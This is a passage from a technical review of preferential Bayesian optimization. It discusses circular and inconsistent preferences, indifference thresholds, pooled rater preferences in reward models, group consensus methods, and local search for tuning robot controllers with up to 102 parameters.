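The three gaps can't all be positive. If the model starts with equal values for the settings, the best fit keeps them equal and predicts 50% for every duel. Repeating the same three answers ten times doesn't change that fit. It only reduces the model's uncertainty that the settings are equally good, even though the wearer decides each duel the same way every time.

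Random error often explains circular answers. If three settings have utilities 2, 1 and 0 and the rater follows the probit link with σ = 1, independent errors make the answers circular about 10% of the time. If the settings are equally good, this rises to 25%. One set of circular answers is therefore weak evidence of circular preferences. Repeating each comparison can show whether the preferences themselves are circular, because random errors average out. A wearer who picks the better of two settings 76% of the time has a 96% chance of picking it in at least five of nine attempts.

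### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Averaging answers works only if each answer has its own error. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* simulates someone comparing 16 room temperatures while draughts make some of them feel better or worse than they should. Each temperature has one fixed error, which affects every comparison it appears in. The standard model treated comparisons of 80 different pairs as having 80 independent errors, when there were only 16. As a result, it fitted the effects of the draughts as real preferences and greatly understated its uncertainty. A version with one error per temperature did better. More comparisons under the same draughts would only have repeated the same 16 errors, but a second visit on a calmer day would have provided new ones.

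Repeating a question also doesn't correct for a change of goal like the 3D artist's. It corrects for a habit of favouring whichever option comes second only if the software varies the order.

### A model that allows circles

*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2022) drops the utility function and models the duels directly. Its function g(a, b) measures how strongly the rater prefers a to b, and the logistic link turns it into a probability. The only constraint is that g(a, b) = −g(b, a), so swapping the options reverses the preference. The usual model is the special case g(a, b) = f(a) − f(b).

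A GP over g needs a kernel that relates the duel between a and b to another duel, between a′ and b′. If g comes from a utility function with kernel k, that kernel has to be

k(a, a′) + k(b, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′)

Chau and colleagues use a more general kernel, which other researchers had already developed for circular relations:

k(a, a′) k(b, b′) − k(a, b′) k(b, a′)

Under the utility kernel, two duels are related if they share even one option. The general kernel multiplies the similarities between options, so two duels are related only if both options in one resemble options in the other.

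Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Let k be 1 between an option and itself and 0 between different options. Consider g for the three duels rock–scissors, scissors–paper and paper–rock.

| | Utility kernel | General kernel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of each g | 2 | 1 |
| Covariance between any two | −1 | 0 |
| Variance of the sum of all three | 3 × 2 + 6 × (−1) = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

Under the utility kernel, the sum has mean zero and no variance, so it is always zero. The three values therefore can't all be positive, and no amount of data will make the model predict that each option beats the next. Under the general kernel, the three values are independent, so a circle has a 25% chance before any data is collected, and repeated answers can raise all three values together. Chau and colleagues prove that the general kernel can approximate essentially any continuous pattern of preferences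 if its base kernel is flexible, as the squared exponential is.

This freedom makes each answer less useful for predicting others. If rock beats scissors and the answer is free of error, the utility kernel raises rock's chance of beating paper from 50% to 67%, while the general kernel leaves it at 50%. A search with a few dozen answers relies heavily on such inferences. The same tutorial measured how much accuracy is lost without them, using 130 answers from a simulated rater with consistent preferences about temperature and humidity. The utility kernel predicted 95% of new answers correctly, compared with 86% for a standard GP classifier, which treats each pair as an arbitrary input, and 85% for a small neural network.

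### How common are circles?

Chau and colleagues simulated contests between 30 items that belonged to hidden groups. The groups of the two items determined which utility function decided each contest. With one group, preferences were consistent, and the utility kernel did better than the general kernel when comparisons were scarce. With two or five groups, the utility kernel's accuracy fell sharply, while the general kernel's held fairly steady.

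They also predicted held-out results in four real datasets:

| Data | Items | General kernel | Utility kernel | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon contests | 35 | 78% | 51% | 71% |
| Flat lizard contests | 77 | 83% | 80% | 77% |
| American football, 19 seasons | 32 | 59% | 51% | 65% |
| Citations between papers | 1,025 | 74% | 66% | 62% |

The general kernel may have beaten the utility kernel simply because the utility kernel fitted these datasets badly. Chau and colleagues take the result as support for the idea that inconsistent preferences are ubiquitous, but the logistic regression in the last column suggests otherwise. They trained it on every pair in both orders, so its weights for the two competitors come out equal and opposite. In effect, it gives each competitor a single score and compares the scores, which makes it a utility model too. It can't represent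 a circle, yet it made the best football predictions and closed most of the gap between the two kernels on the chameleon data. The citation data can't contain many circles, since papers almost always cite earlier ones.

None of the four datasets contains human judgments, so they also provide little evidence about raters. The tutorial recommends looking for the cause of a contradiction, such as noise, differences too small to perceive, or competing criteria, before concluding that someone's preferences are circular.

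### When no option is best

If preferences really are circular, there may be no best option to find. González and colleagues look for the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other more often than not. Rock-paper-scissors has no such option. Chau and colleagues cite a study of search-engine ranking methods in which cases without a Condorcet winner far outnumbered cases with one.

According to *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025), recent research has turned to the *Borda winner*, the option with the highest average chance of beating the others. This average is the soft Copeland score. Some option always has the highest average, but it may not satisfy the rater. If the rater's preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, all three options score the same, and the rater would prefer another option to whichever one the software recommends. At that point, asking what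 the rater is trying to achieve is probably more useful than running another duel.

### Differences too small to notice

Many contradictions come from near-ties. A hearing-aid wearer may hear no difference between neighbouring treble settings but easily tell the two ends of the range apart. A model therefore can't treat "no difference" as "equal utility", because a chain of such answers would make every setting in the range equal.

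Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, add a threshold γ, the just-noticeable difference, to the probit model. Let Δ be the new option's utility minus the old one's. The rater perceives Δ plus noise with standard deviation √2 σ, and reports a preference only if the result is further than γ from zero:

P(new one better) = Φ((Δ − γ) / (√2 σ))

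P(old one better) = Φ((−Δ − γ) / (√2 σ))

The remaining probability goes to "no difference". With γ and σ both at 0.04, the formulas give:

| Utility gap Δ | New one better | No difference | Old one better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 86% | 14% | under 1% |

The software estimates both γ and the utilities from the rater's answers. It therefore uses a report of no difference as evidence that the gap in utility is small, whereas LineCoSpar and the optimizer in the 360-rater experiment discarded such reports.

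The method, CPBO, compares each new candidate with the one before it. Its main application is a machine that turns plant protein into a meat substitute. A new sample takes 5 to 10 minutes to produce, and the operator has to judge it while it is warm, so only the previous sample is available for comparison.

Reusing a sample also saves money. Suppose producing a sample and making a comparison each cost 1, and the budget is 100. Two new samples per question allow 33 comparisons, while one new sample per question allows 50. Comparing each new sample with five old ones allows 80 comparisons but only 16 samples. Erarslan and colleagues tested these three patterns with EUBO on simulated problems. Reusing the previous sample worked best when the two costs were similar. Comparing each sample with several old ones helped when production was much more expensive. When comparisons were the main expense,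 using two new samples per question was slightly better than the other patterns.

CPBO chooses the candidate whose comparison with the last sample should reveal the most about the highest achievable utility. The rater's answer reveals little if the two samples will almost certainly seem identical or if one is obviously better, so CPBO favours candidates whose expected difference from the last sample is close to the threshold.

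The main test used seven standard functions and a simulated rater with γ = 0.04. EUBO also had to reuse the previous candidate, and it can't use a report of no difference. The table gives the regret of the recommended setting after 30 rounds, averaged over 30 runs.

| Function | Random pairs with no noticeable difference | EUBO | CPBO, threshold fixed at 0 | CPBO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
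| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Six-Hump | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Levy13 | 17% | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Bukin6 | 10% | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Cross-Tray | 20% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.150 |
| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

CPBO had the lowest regret throughout, and the difference was statistically significant on every function except Cross-Tray. Without the threshold, it beat EUBO only on Branin, so most of the gain came from modelling indifference. CPBO also learned more about the rest of each function. It ranked 68 to 99% of random pairs correctly across the functions, compared with 60 to 78% for EUBO.

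The simulated rater followed CPBO's own formula, which favours CPBO. On the two functions where Erarslan and colleagues varied the rater's threshold for noticing a difference, EUBO did better when the rater could detect any difference, and CPBO did better once about 10% of random pairs seemed the same. Over a wide range of thresholds, CPBO even did better than it had with a perfectly discerning rater, presumably because a "no difference" answer gives some information about the size of a gap, while a choice gives only its direction.

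Three operators then tuned the machine's temperature, water feed and screw speed over 30 rounds, with the first 15 settings fixed in advance. Each reported no difference two to four times, which is close to the rate at which CPBO began to do better in simulation. All three were satisfied with the final product, and when they tried one to four times to improve on it by hand, they didn't prefer any of the results. The trial had no comparison method, so it shows that CPBO is practical but not that it beats an ordinary search.

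CPBO cannot detect a bias towards the latest sample. An operator with that bias would tend to rate each sample above the one before, and the model would treat these ratings as steady improvement.

### What pooled answers measure

Contradictions can also appear when every rater is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a model doesn't include who gave which answer, these majorities look like a single circular set of preferences.

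RLHF usually trains a reward model on answers pooled in this way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a single utility fitted to such data ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average rate at which each one beats the alternatives. The result assumes the logistic link, unlimited data and random pairs.

The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for each option, averaged over its rivals, matches the observed average. An option's predicted win rate rises with its utility, so the option that wins more often must get the higher utility. (The proof also allows for a small penalty that keeps the utilities finite, which doesn't affect the order.)

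Win rates don't show how much each rater stands to gain or lose. For example, an office might be choosing between two lighting settings, A and B, where B has a utility of 0 for everyone. 60% of the staff find A slightly nicer and give it a utility of 1, but it gives the other 40% migraines, so its utility for them is −10. The average utility of A is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, which is lower than B's. Yet if nobody makes a mistake, A wins 60% of the duels, and its fitted utility is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Changing −10 to −1,000 would leave every answer the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, however many there are.

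Noisy answers reveal a little about how strongly raters prefer an option, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. If everyone follows the logistic link, the 60% who prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, and the migraine sufferers almost never do. A then wins 44% of duels, and the model correctly ranks B higher. But if the 60% preferred A by 2 instead of 1, A would win 53% of duels despite an average utility of −2.8. The migraine sufferers already choose B almost every time, so their answers can't show how much stronger their preference is.

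The other options on offer matter too. Going back to error-free answers and the original utilities, add a setting C that everyone finds slightly worse than B, but which still beats A for the migraine sufferers:

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

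Now B comes first, although 60% still prefer A to B. If the extra setting had been a slightly worse copy of A, A would have scored 80% and B 40%. Whoever picks the options can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's preferences. A PBO algorithm has the same influence, since it chooses the pairs and an option's win rate depends on the options it is compared with.

Raters can also manipulate the result. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, A would score 60%, B 40% and C 50%, so A, the lighting they wanted, would win.

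Pooling is much safer when the disagreement has the same size and shape for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted model then ranks options by average utility, if deviations from that average are independent between options and the noise is reasonably well behaved. Random slips usually produce disagreement of this kind, but harm that falls on one group does not.

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of utilities for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters had judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. One version of the new model did so on 32% when they used its average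 score, but on only 13% when they used the pessimistic end of each answer's range. The benefit came from being cautious about answers on which raters disagreed. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### Keeping the raters' preferences apart

A mixture model can separate conflicting criteria even when the answers are unlabelled. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Dubey, De Peuter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each answer comes from one of several *archetypes*, such as a cost-conscious one and a safety-conscious one. Each archetype has its own weights for a set of measured outcomes. Some questions offer pairs for which the archetypes confidently predict different answers, to help identify the archetype, and others refine the weights within it.

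The approach suits either a mixed group or one person whose priorities vary. Dubey and colleagues report that it beat existing methods on artificial problems and a chemical process design. It has two drawbacks for a rater whose priorities drift. The model draws the archetype independently for each answer and ignores the order of the answers, so old priorities count as much as current ones. It also recommends the design with the highest average utility across archetypes, which may be a compromise that suits none of them.

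When each person can have their own setting, the search doesn't have to find a compromise between people. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) keeps a separate GP for every earlier user. A new user's search starts with equal weight on all of these models and none on the new user's own model, which has no data yet. The animation gallery, by contrast, started from a single average of earlier sessions.

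People who share lighting have to choose it as a group. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) learns one utility function per person and then combines them by a rule chosen in advance. The rule sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives each one ρ times the weight of the one before. At ρ = 1 it is a plain average, and as ρ approaches 0 only the worst-off person counts. If three people gained 1 from new lighting and two lost 1, the group would adopt it under the plain average, with a score of +0.2, but keep the old lighting at ρ = 0.5, where the score would be −0.55.

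People may also vote differently in front of colleagues. Adachi and colleagues model each person's public utility as a weighted average of the group's private utilities. In their two-person example, the leader's public utility is 90% their own and 10% the follower's, while the follower's is 60% the leader's and 40% their own. Adding up the public utilities counts the leader's preferences three times as much as the follower's, and the apparent best option moves from 0.82 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adachi and colleagues prove that, unless everyone has the same favourite, no combination rule in the class they consider gives the right winner under every possible pattern of influence.

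Their algorithm therefore adds some private votes:

1. Find the option with the largest plausible gain for the group over the previous option, and hold a public vote between the two.
2. If the model is still too uncertain about that pair, hold a private vote on it as well.
3. Use both kinds of vote to update the private utilities and the pattern of influence.

Once the algorithm has identified the pattern, it can estimate private utilities from the public votes. In the two-person example, the follower's private utility is three times their public utility minus twice the leader's. This calculation magnifies errors in the estimates. The regret bound shows that the average regret and the share of rounds with a private vote both fall towards zero if the votes contain enough information to identify the pattern. On four tasks, including office temperature and travel planning, the algorithm had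 lower regret than simpler versions of itself, one of which treated the group as a single person.

Because utilities have no common unit, Adachi and colleagues have to assume that everyone follows the same logistic link. Under that assumption, two coworkers with equally bad migraines would carry different weights if one answered more erratically.

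## Tests of scaling up to 102 parameters

The largest search with real users so far, for the animation gallery, had 12 parameters and did only a little better than chance. Robot controllers can have dozens or hundreds of parameters. Each extra parameter increases the number of answers the search needs, the computing time per question, and the rater's total time. A method can reduce one of these without reducing the others. For instance, LineCoSpar's random lines made the computing fast but did not make each answer more informative.

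### The smallest possible number of answers

Suppose each parameter has ten levels and any combination might be the best. Six parameters give a million combinations. A yes/no answer provides at most one *bit* of information, enough to halve the remaining combinations, so finding the best one takes at least log₂(10⁶) ≈ 20 answers. With d parameters, the minimum is d × log₂(10), or about 3.3 answers per parameter.

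Errors raise the minimum. If the rater gives the wrong answer at random with probability p, each answer carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 20% that is 0.28 bits.

| Parameters | Minimum answers, no errors | Minimum answers, 20% errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 20 | about 72 |
| 33 | 110 | about 395 |
| 102 | 339 | about 1,220 |

A utility with no pattern needs far more duels. If learning that one combination beats another says nothing about the rest, every combination but the winner has to lose a duel, which takes 999,999 duels for six parameters. The search needs far fewer if comfort has a single peak along each parameter, wherever the other parameters are set. Comparing two neighbouring levels in the middle then shows which half contains the peak, so four duels are enough for each parameter, or 24 for all six.

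The minimum assumes that every combination is equally likely to be the best, so some kinds of structure lower it. If only three of 102 parameters matter and nobody knows which, there are 171,700 possible trios with 1,000 combinations each, and the minimum falls from 339 answers to 28. If all 102 parameters matter but being one level off on each is acceptable, the minimum is 178.

### Why smoothness helps less with more parameters

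The squared exponential kernel strongly correlates only nearby settings, and with many parameters few settings are close together. If each of d parameters runs from 0 to 1, the squared distance between two random settings averages d/6, so the typical distance is 1 with six parameters and 4.1 with 102. At a lengthscale of 0.5, the correlation across that distance is e^(−d/3), which is 0.14 with six parameters, 0.0003 with 24 and practically zero with 102. An answer about one setting then leaves the model's predictions for almost all the others unchanged.

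*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) gives an example of this problem with 24 parameters and a lengthscale of 0.5. The model treated even 5,000 tests, spread evenly over the range, as practically unrelated.

The regret bounds worsen for the same reason. For the squared exponential kernel, the standard bound on their information term, Γ(T), grows like (log T)^(d+1), so each parameter adds one to the exponent. A function with a lengthscale of 0.5 can behave differently in each half of each parameter's range, which gives 64 regions with six parameters and about 5 × 10³⁰ with 102. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the classic results as showing that regret increases exponentially with dimension. These are worst-case results over every function the kernel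 allows, and a real utility function may be much simpler.

### Three ways to search near a good setting

One response is to improve a setting that already works rather than search the whole range. Menn and colleagues' *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (June 2026) adapts three such methods to use duels instead of numerical scores.

The simplest, TuRPBO, searches inside a *trust region*, a box around the best setting found so far:

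1. Start with a box whose sides are 0.8 long, on the scale where each parameter runs from 0 to 1. Stretch it along parameters with long lengthscales and narrow it along those with short ones.
2. Use Thompson sampling to pick a setting inside the box, and ask the rater to compare it with the current best.
3. If the new setting wins, it becomes the best and the box moves to it.
4. After d wins in a row, double the sides. After d losses in a row (or four, if d is smaller), halve them. Once the sides are shorter than 0.008, start again with a new box.

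With 102 parameters, the box shrinks only after 102 straight losses, so it can shrink at most ten times in 1,020 duels. The main risk is that the search settles on a minor peak. In the original version for numerical scores, a restart also discards all earlier data. Namura and Takemori (2024), in *Regional Expected Improvement for Efficient Trust Region Selection in High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, instead use that data to place the new box where expected improvement is highest on average.

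GIPBO estimates the direction in which utility rises fastest. The slope of a GP is itself a GP, so the model provides both an estimate of the slope at the current setting and the uncertainty of that estimate. GIPBO picks d nearby settings one at a time, each chosen to reduce this uncertainty as much as possible, and the rater compares each with the best of the nearby settings so far. GIPBO then moves a fixed distance in the direction of the estimated slope, without checking whether the new setting is better. Choosing the nearby settings is slow because the software has to refit the model for both outcomes of every candidate comparison. A faster version, GIPBOr, picks them at random.

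PrefSQP also uses curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. The rater compares the current setting with d random settings within a distance of 0.05. From the updated model, PrefSQP reads off the slope g and the matrix of second derivatives H, treats the utility as a smooth dome with that slope and curvature, and aims for the top:

p = −H⁻¹g

Suppose two parameters both have a slope of 2, but the curvature is −4 for one and −40 for the other. The dome's top is 0.5 away along the first parameter and only 0.05 away along the second. A method that used only the slopes would move equally far along both and overshoot the top along the second. Finally, PrefSQP uses Thompson sampling to choose how far to move towards the top.

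With 102 parameters, H has 5,253 separate entries, and each step adds only 102 yes/no answers. Most of the estimated curvature must therefore come from the kernel's assumptions and from earlier answers. Menn and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether the estimate is accurate enough to be useful.

### Where local search won and lost

The first tests used functions drawn from a GP, with 8 to 96 parameters and a lengthscale of 0.1 or 0.5. Each search started from two random settings and tried ten more per parameter, and each test had ten runs. The simulated rater compared utilities after adding noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the function's range.

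Local search did best on rough functions with many parameters, where PrefSQP was especially strong. TuRPBO was the most reliable across all the tests. The local methods had less of an advantage on the smoother functions, and sometimes got stuck near a poor starting point and finished behind methods that searched the whole range. TuRPBO escaped bad starts more easily because the first box it searches is so wide.

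On standard test functions with 6 to 64 parameters, PrefSQP consistently beat GIPBO, so the curvature estimates helped. It also beat TuRPBO on the 64-parameter function but lost to it on the 6-parameter one.

The hardest tests used two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper with 33 parameters and a two-legged walker with 102. The parameters are the weights that turn sensor readings into motor commands. Menn and colleagues first tried five random controllers per parameter and started each search from the best. Each search then tried ten more controllers per parameter, 330 for the hopper and 1,020 for the walker. The table gives the average score of the best controller found and the total score of all controllers tried. GLISp is a global method that doesn't use a GP.

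| Method | Search | Hopper, best | Hopper, total | Walker, best | Walker, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TuRPBO | Local | 768 | 91,796 | 275 | 37,517 |
| GIPBO | Local | 489 | 90,767 | – | – |
| GIPBOr | Local | 453 | 82,143 | 267 | 40,389 |
| PrefSQP | Local | 427 | 81,884 | 202 | 31,895 |
| qEUBO | Global | 629 | 7,324 | 122 | −6,975 |
| GLISp | Global | 630 | 17,457 | 112 | −5,921 |
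| Evenly spread settings | None | 360 | 4,888 | 113 | −6,580 |

On the walker, every local method found a much better controller than the global methods, which did no better than trying evenly spread settings. On the hopper, only TuRPBO finished ahead of qEUBO and GLISp, and the other three local methods finished behind them. TuRPBO's lead was small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 300.

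The total scores favour local search much more clearly. On the hopper, TuRPBO's total was more than 12 times qEUBO's, because TuRPBO repeatedly tested variations on a controller that worked while qEUBO repeatedly tested controllers that failed. The total score matters when a person has to experience every setting, as the wearer of an exoskeleton does.

These results depended on starting from a good controller. When the searches began from two random controllers, the slope-based methods found worse controllers than random search did, and TuRPBO was no better than random search on the hopper. This is probably because, when a controller makes the robot fall over immediately, most small changes to it don't prevent the fall, so there is no slope to follow. An engineer who already has a working controller can skip the initial trials. Otherwise, finding a starting point this way takes 165 extra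 trials for the hopper and 510 for the walker.

A human rater would also struggle to judge such small differences. If utility rises steadily from its lowest to its highest value over a distance of 1, a step of 0.05 in the direction of steepest increase changes it by 5% of its range. At the noise level in these tests, the rater would pick the better of the two settings only 64% of the time, and less often for steps in other directions. Spread evenly over 102 parameters, a distance of 0.05 changes each one by about half a percent. A person watching two robots would often see no difference, an answer the simulated rater never gave.

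### Computing time and the rater's time

The GP relates every setting tried so far to every other, and the time for each update grows with the cube of their number. With ten settings per parameter, three times as many parameters means about 27 times as much work per update, and three times as many updates. The measured times on eight processor cores were as follows:

| Method | Hopper, whole search | Hopper, per question | Walker, whole search | Walker, per question |
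| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TuRPBO | 8 minutes | 1.5 s | 4.7 hours | 17 s |
| PrefSQP | 6 minutes | 1.1 s | 4.2 hours | 15 s |
| GIPBO | 4.4 hours | 48 s | – | – |
| GIPBOr | 35 seconds | 0.1 s | 3 minutes | 0.2 s |
| qEUBO | 24 minutes | 4.3 s | 6.3 hours | 22 s |

On the walker, GIPBOr found a controller almost as good as TuRPBO's in about a hundredth of the computing time. GIPBO became so slow that Menn and colleagues didn't run it on the walker.

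Doumont and colleagues point out that a linear model avoids the cubic growth. For N observations and d parameters, its computing time is proportional to N × d² instead of N³. With ten observations per parameter, this reduces the computation to roughly a hundredth. Their figures are for numerical scores, but a linear utility fitted to duels would also have only about d weights to estimate.

Faster computing doesn't shorten the rater's work. Nobody has timed a person on the walking tasks, so the estimates below use the times for pairwise choices in the 360-rater experiment and for LineCoSpar's volunteers, who averaged two minutes per gait.

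| Time per question | 330 questions (33 parameters) | 1,020 questions (102 parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 seconds, as for photos | 39 minutes | 2 hours |
| 40 seconds, as for summaries | 3.7 hours | 11 hours |
| 2 minutes, as for exoskeleton gaits | 11 hours | 34 hours |

These estimates leave out breaks, computing time and the trials needed to find a starting point. Judging short clips of a 33-parameter robot would be feasible, but judging 1,020 exoskeleton gaits would take most people several weeks of sessions, and their preferences might well change in that time.

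Even then, the answers could not reliably identify the best setting on a ten-level grid. If 20% of answers are wrong, ten answers per parameter provide at most 2.8 bits about each parameter, enough to distinguish about seven levels. A search of this length can still find a much better controller.

Showing more options at once reduces the number of decisions. In a test with 32 parameters, qEUBO did about equally well with larger batches for the same number of settings tried, and batches of four required a quarter as many decisions. The rater still has to watch every clip, so this saves the most time when deciding takes longer than watching.

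### Assuming that few directions matter

If only a few combinations of parameters affect the utility, a search can ignore the rest. The number of combinations that matter is called the *effective dimension*. The user usually doesn't know which combinations these are, so several methods pick a small set of directions at random, which may or may not include them.

*Increasing the Scope as You Learn* (Papenmeier, Nardi and Poloczek, 2023) describes two of these methods. REMBO uses a random matrix to turn a few controls into values for all the parameters. If the parameters have no limits, it can reach an optimum with at least as many controls as there are effective dimensions. Any real device limits its parameters, however, so the best setting may lie outside the region REMBO searches. HeSBO avoids REMBO's distortion by assigning each parameter to one randomly chosen control, which moves it either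 up or down.

HeSBO fails when two important parameters share a control and need different values. With k controls and m important parameters, the chance that they all get separate controls is

k × (k − 1) × … × (k − m + 1) / kᵐ

For three important parameters and ten controls, this is (10 × 9 × 8)/1,000 = 72%. The gain is large, since the minimum number of answers for ten controls is 34, compared with 339 for 102 parameters. But if 20 parameters matter, it takes 1,000 controls to raise the chance to about 80%, and by then the method has saved little. (Sharing a control isn't always fatal. Two parameters may happen to need matching values.)

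The number of controls is hard to choose without knowing the effective dimension. Having too few may put every good setting out of reach, and having too many slows the search. The paper's own method, BAxUS, starts with a few controls and splits them as data accumulate. Each new control keeps the value of the one it was split from, so all the earlier observations remain usable. BAxUS also spreads the parameters evenly over the controls, which raises the chance of success in the example with 102 parameters from 72% to 74%.

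These methods use numerical scores. Menn and colleagues cite a 2023 version for duels by Zhang and others, which also assumes a low effective dimension. They put LineCoSpar and projective PBO in the same category, but a search that takes a new line each round can eventually reach any setting, even if many directions matter.

Besides changing the search, projective PBO asks the user to pick the best point on a whole line of settings, for example by moving a slider. Choosing one of ten distinguishable positions gives up to 3.3 bits, so the minimum number of answers for 102 parameters falls from 339 to 102. In simulations with up to 20 parameters, *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2020) found that random questions of this kind did much better than random duels, and concluded that they are preferable whenever the user can answer them.

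A slider saves time only if the result changes as the user moves it. That works for the colours of a photo, but the wearer of an exoskeleton would have to walk to test each slider position. For images, a generative model can also cut the number of controls, since it can turn a few inputs into a complete picture.

### Longer lengthscales instead of smaller searches

All of these methods are based on the assumption that ordinary Bayesian optimization breaks down with many parameters. Hvarfner and colleagues argue that the usual lengthscales cause this. Distances between settings grow with the square root of the number of parameters, so they let the lengthscale grow at the same rate. The most probable lengthscale under their prior is about 0.5 with six parameters, 1.0 with 24 and 2.1 with 102. The correlation between two typical settings is then 0.14 for any number of parameters.

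The rule amounts to assuming that the utility is simple and that each parameter has only a modest effect. Because it is a prior, the data can still shorten the lengthscale of a parameter that matters more. With this change and little else, ordinary Bayesian optimization came first on three of five standard tasks with 124 to 6,392 parameters, and second on the other two. On artificial functions where only four or six parameters mattered, a method designed for that situation did best on average and the new rule came second.

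This success is consistent with the counting argument. Finding the best of ten levels for each of 6,392 parameters takes about 21,000 bits of information, and searches on this task typically use 1,000 scores. Doumont and colleagues note that 1,000 scores are too few to determine even the slope at a single point. The searches found much better settings than they started with, but nobody knows how far those were from the best.

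Later papers disagree about why the longer lengthscales work:

- **Fitting failures.** Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, found that if the software starts from a short lengthscale, the data give it no detectable signal to change it, so it stays where it started. Simply starting from a longer value was enough to match the best methods. With around 1,000 parameters, they attribute the good results to searching near the best settings so far, and not to an accurate model.
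- **Even simpler models.** Doumont and colleagues replaced the usual kernel with a linear one, after projecting the settings onto a sphere so that the search wouldn't run to the edges of the range. It matched the best methods on six tasks with 60 to 6,392 parameters. It was usually worse at predicting the scores of evenly spread settings, and the paper has no full explanation for why it optimized so well.
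- **Scaling inside the box.** Tang and Paulson (2026), in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, showed that trust regions have the same problem as the full range. With a lengthscale of 0.5, a box with sides of 0.4 or more and at least 40 parameters, the model learns almost nothing from one test about another. They made the lengthscale proportional to the side of the box as well as to √d, and their method beat both the standard trust region and Hvarfner's rule on problems with 50 to 100 parameters.
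- **A larger comparison.** Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026), in *BO-Arena*, reran the leading methods on six tasks in November 2026. Hvarfner's method led or tied on most of them, and adding trust regions to it brought no improvement.

The last two findings conflict, and differences between the tests could explain why. Tang and Paulson updated the lengthscales of most methods only every ten tests to save time, and Doumont and colleagues suspect in *BO-Arena* that infrequent updates weakened Hvarfner's method in another recent paper. *BO-Arena* also didn't test a box whose lengthscale shrinks as the box does. In its tests on three artificial functions with 100 parameters, a different method clearly won each time, so rankings of PBO methods on a handful of such functions are weak evidence too.

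### Whether the result holds for duels

All of these papers used numerical scores, but part of the argument also applies to PBO. PBO uses the same kernels, so with short lengthscales an answer changes predictions only for settings close to the two compared. The same fitting failure can also occur in PBO. The lengthscale influences the predicted answers only through the correlations between settings. If these are all practically zero, a slightly longer lengthscale leaves them there, and the software gets no signal to change it, whether the data are scores or preferences.

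It is less clear that longer lengthscales would help PBO as much. A duel carries at most one bit of information, while a score can carry several, so a PBO search has less data to correct a prior that is too smooth. A smoother model also predicts smaller differences between neighbouring settings, and raters are least reliable when comparing options that are nearly equal.

The tests by Menn and colleagues can't settle this, because they kept every lengthscale in qEUBO and the local methods between 0.05 and 0.5. The upper limit stops the slope-based methods from taking overly large steps, but it is below the typical lengthscales that Hvarfner's rule would give, about 1.2 for the hopper and 2.1 for the walker. qEUBO therefore had to search the walker's whole range with a model in which distant settings are unrelated, which may be why it did no better than evenly spread settings.

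The cap doesn't explain the results on rough random functions. Their true lengthscale was 0.1, and local search did best even when every method was given that value. Longer lengthscales would have made the model wrong. For the walking robots, the obvious next experiment is to run qEUBO with the cap removed and the lengthscale scaled to the number of parameters. If it did as well as TuRPBO, a PBO search with 102 parameters might not need a trust region, although it could still expose the rater to more bad settings during the search.

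## Steering image and language models through a few inputs

The walking robot had 102 parameters, while the image generator SDXL works with about 16,000 numbers for each picture, far too many to tune by comparisons. But because of its training, most of SDXL's outputs already look like plausible pictures. A search can therefore keep the model's weights fixed, vary a few inputs, and ask a person only which of several pictures is best. The same approach works for language models, usually by varying the *prompt*, the written instruction.

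### Finding a picture that words can't describe

Someone who wants a picture of their childhood street can get close by describing it to an image model. Eventually, more description stops helping, but they can still tell which of several pictures looks most like the street. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* uses these judgments in a method called MultiBO.

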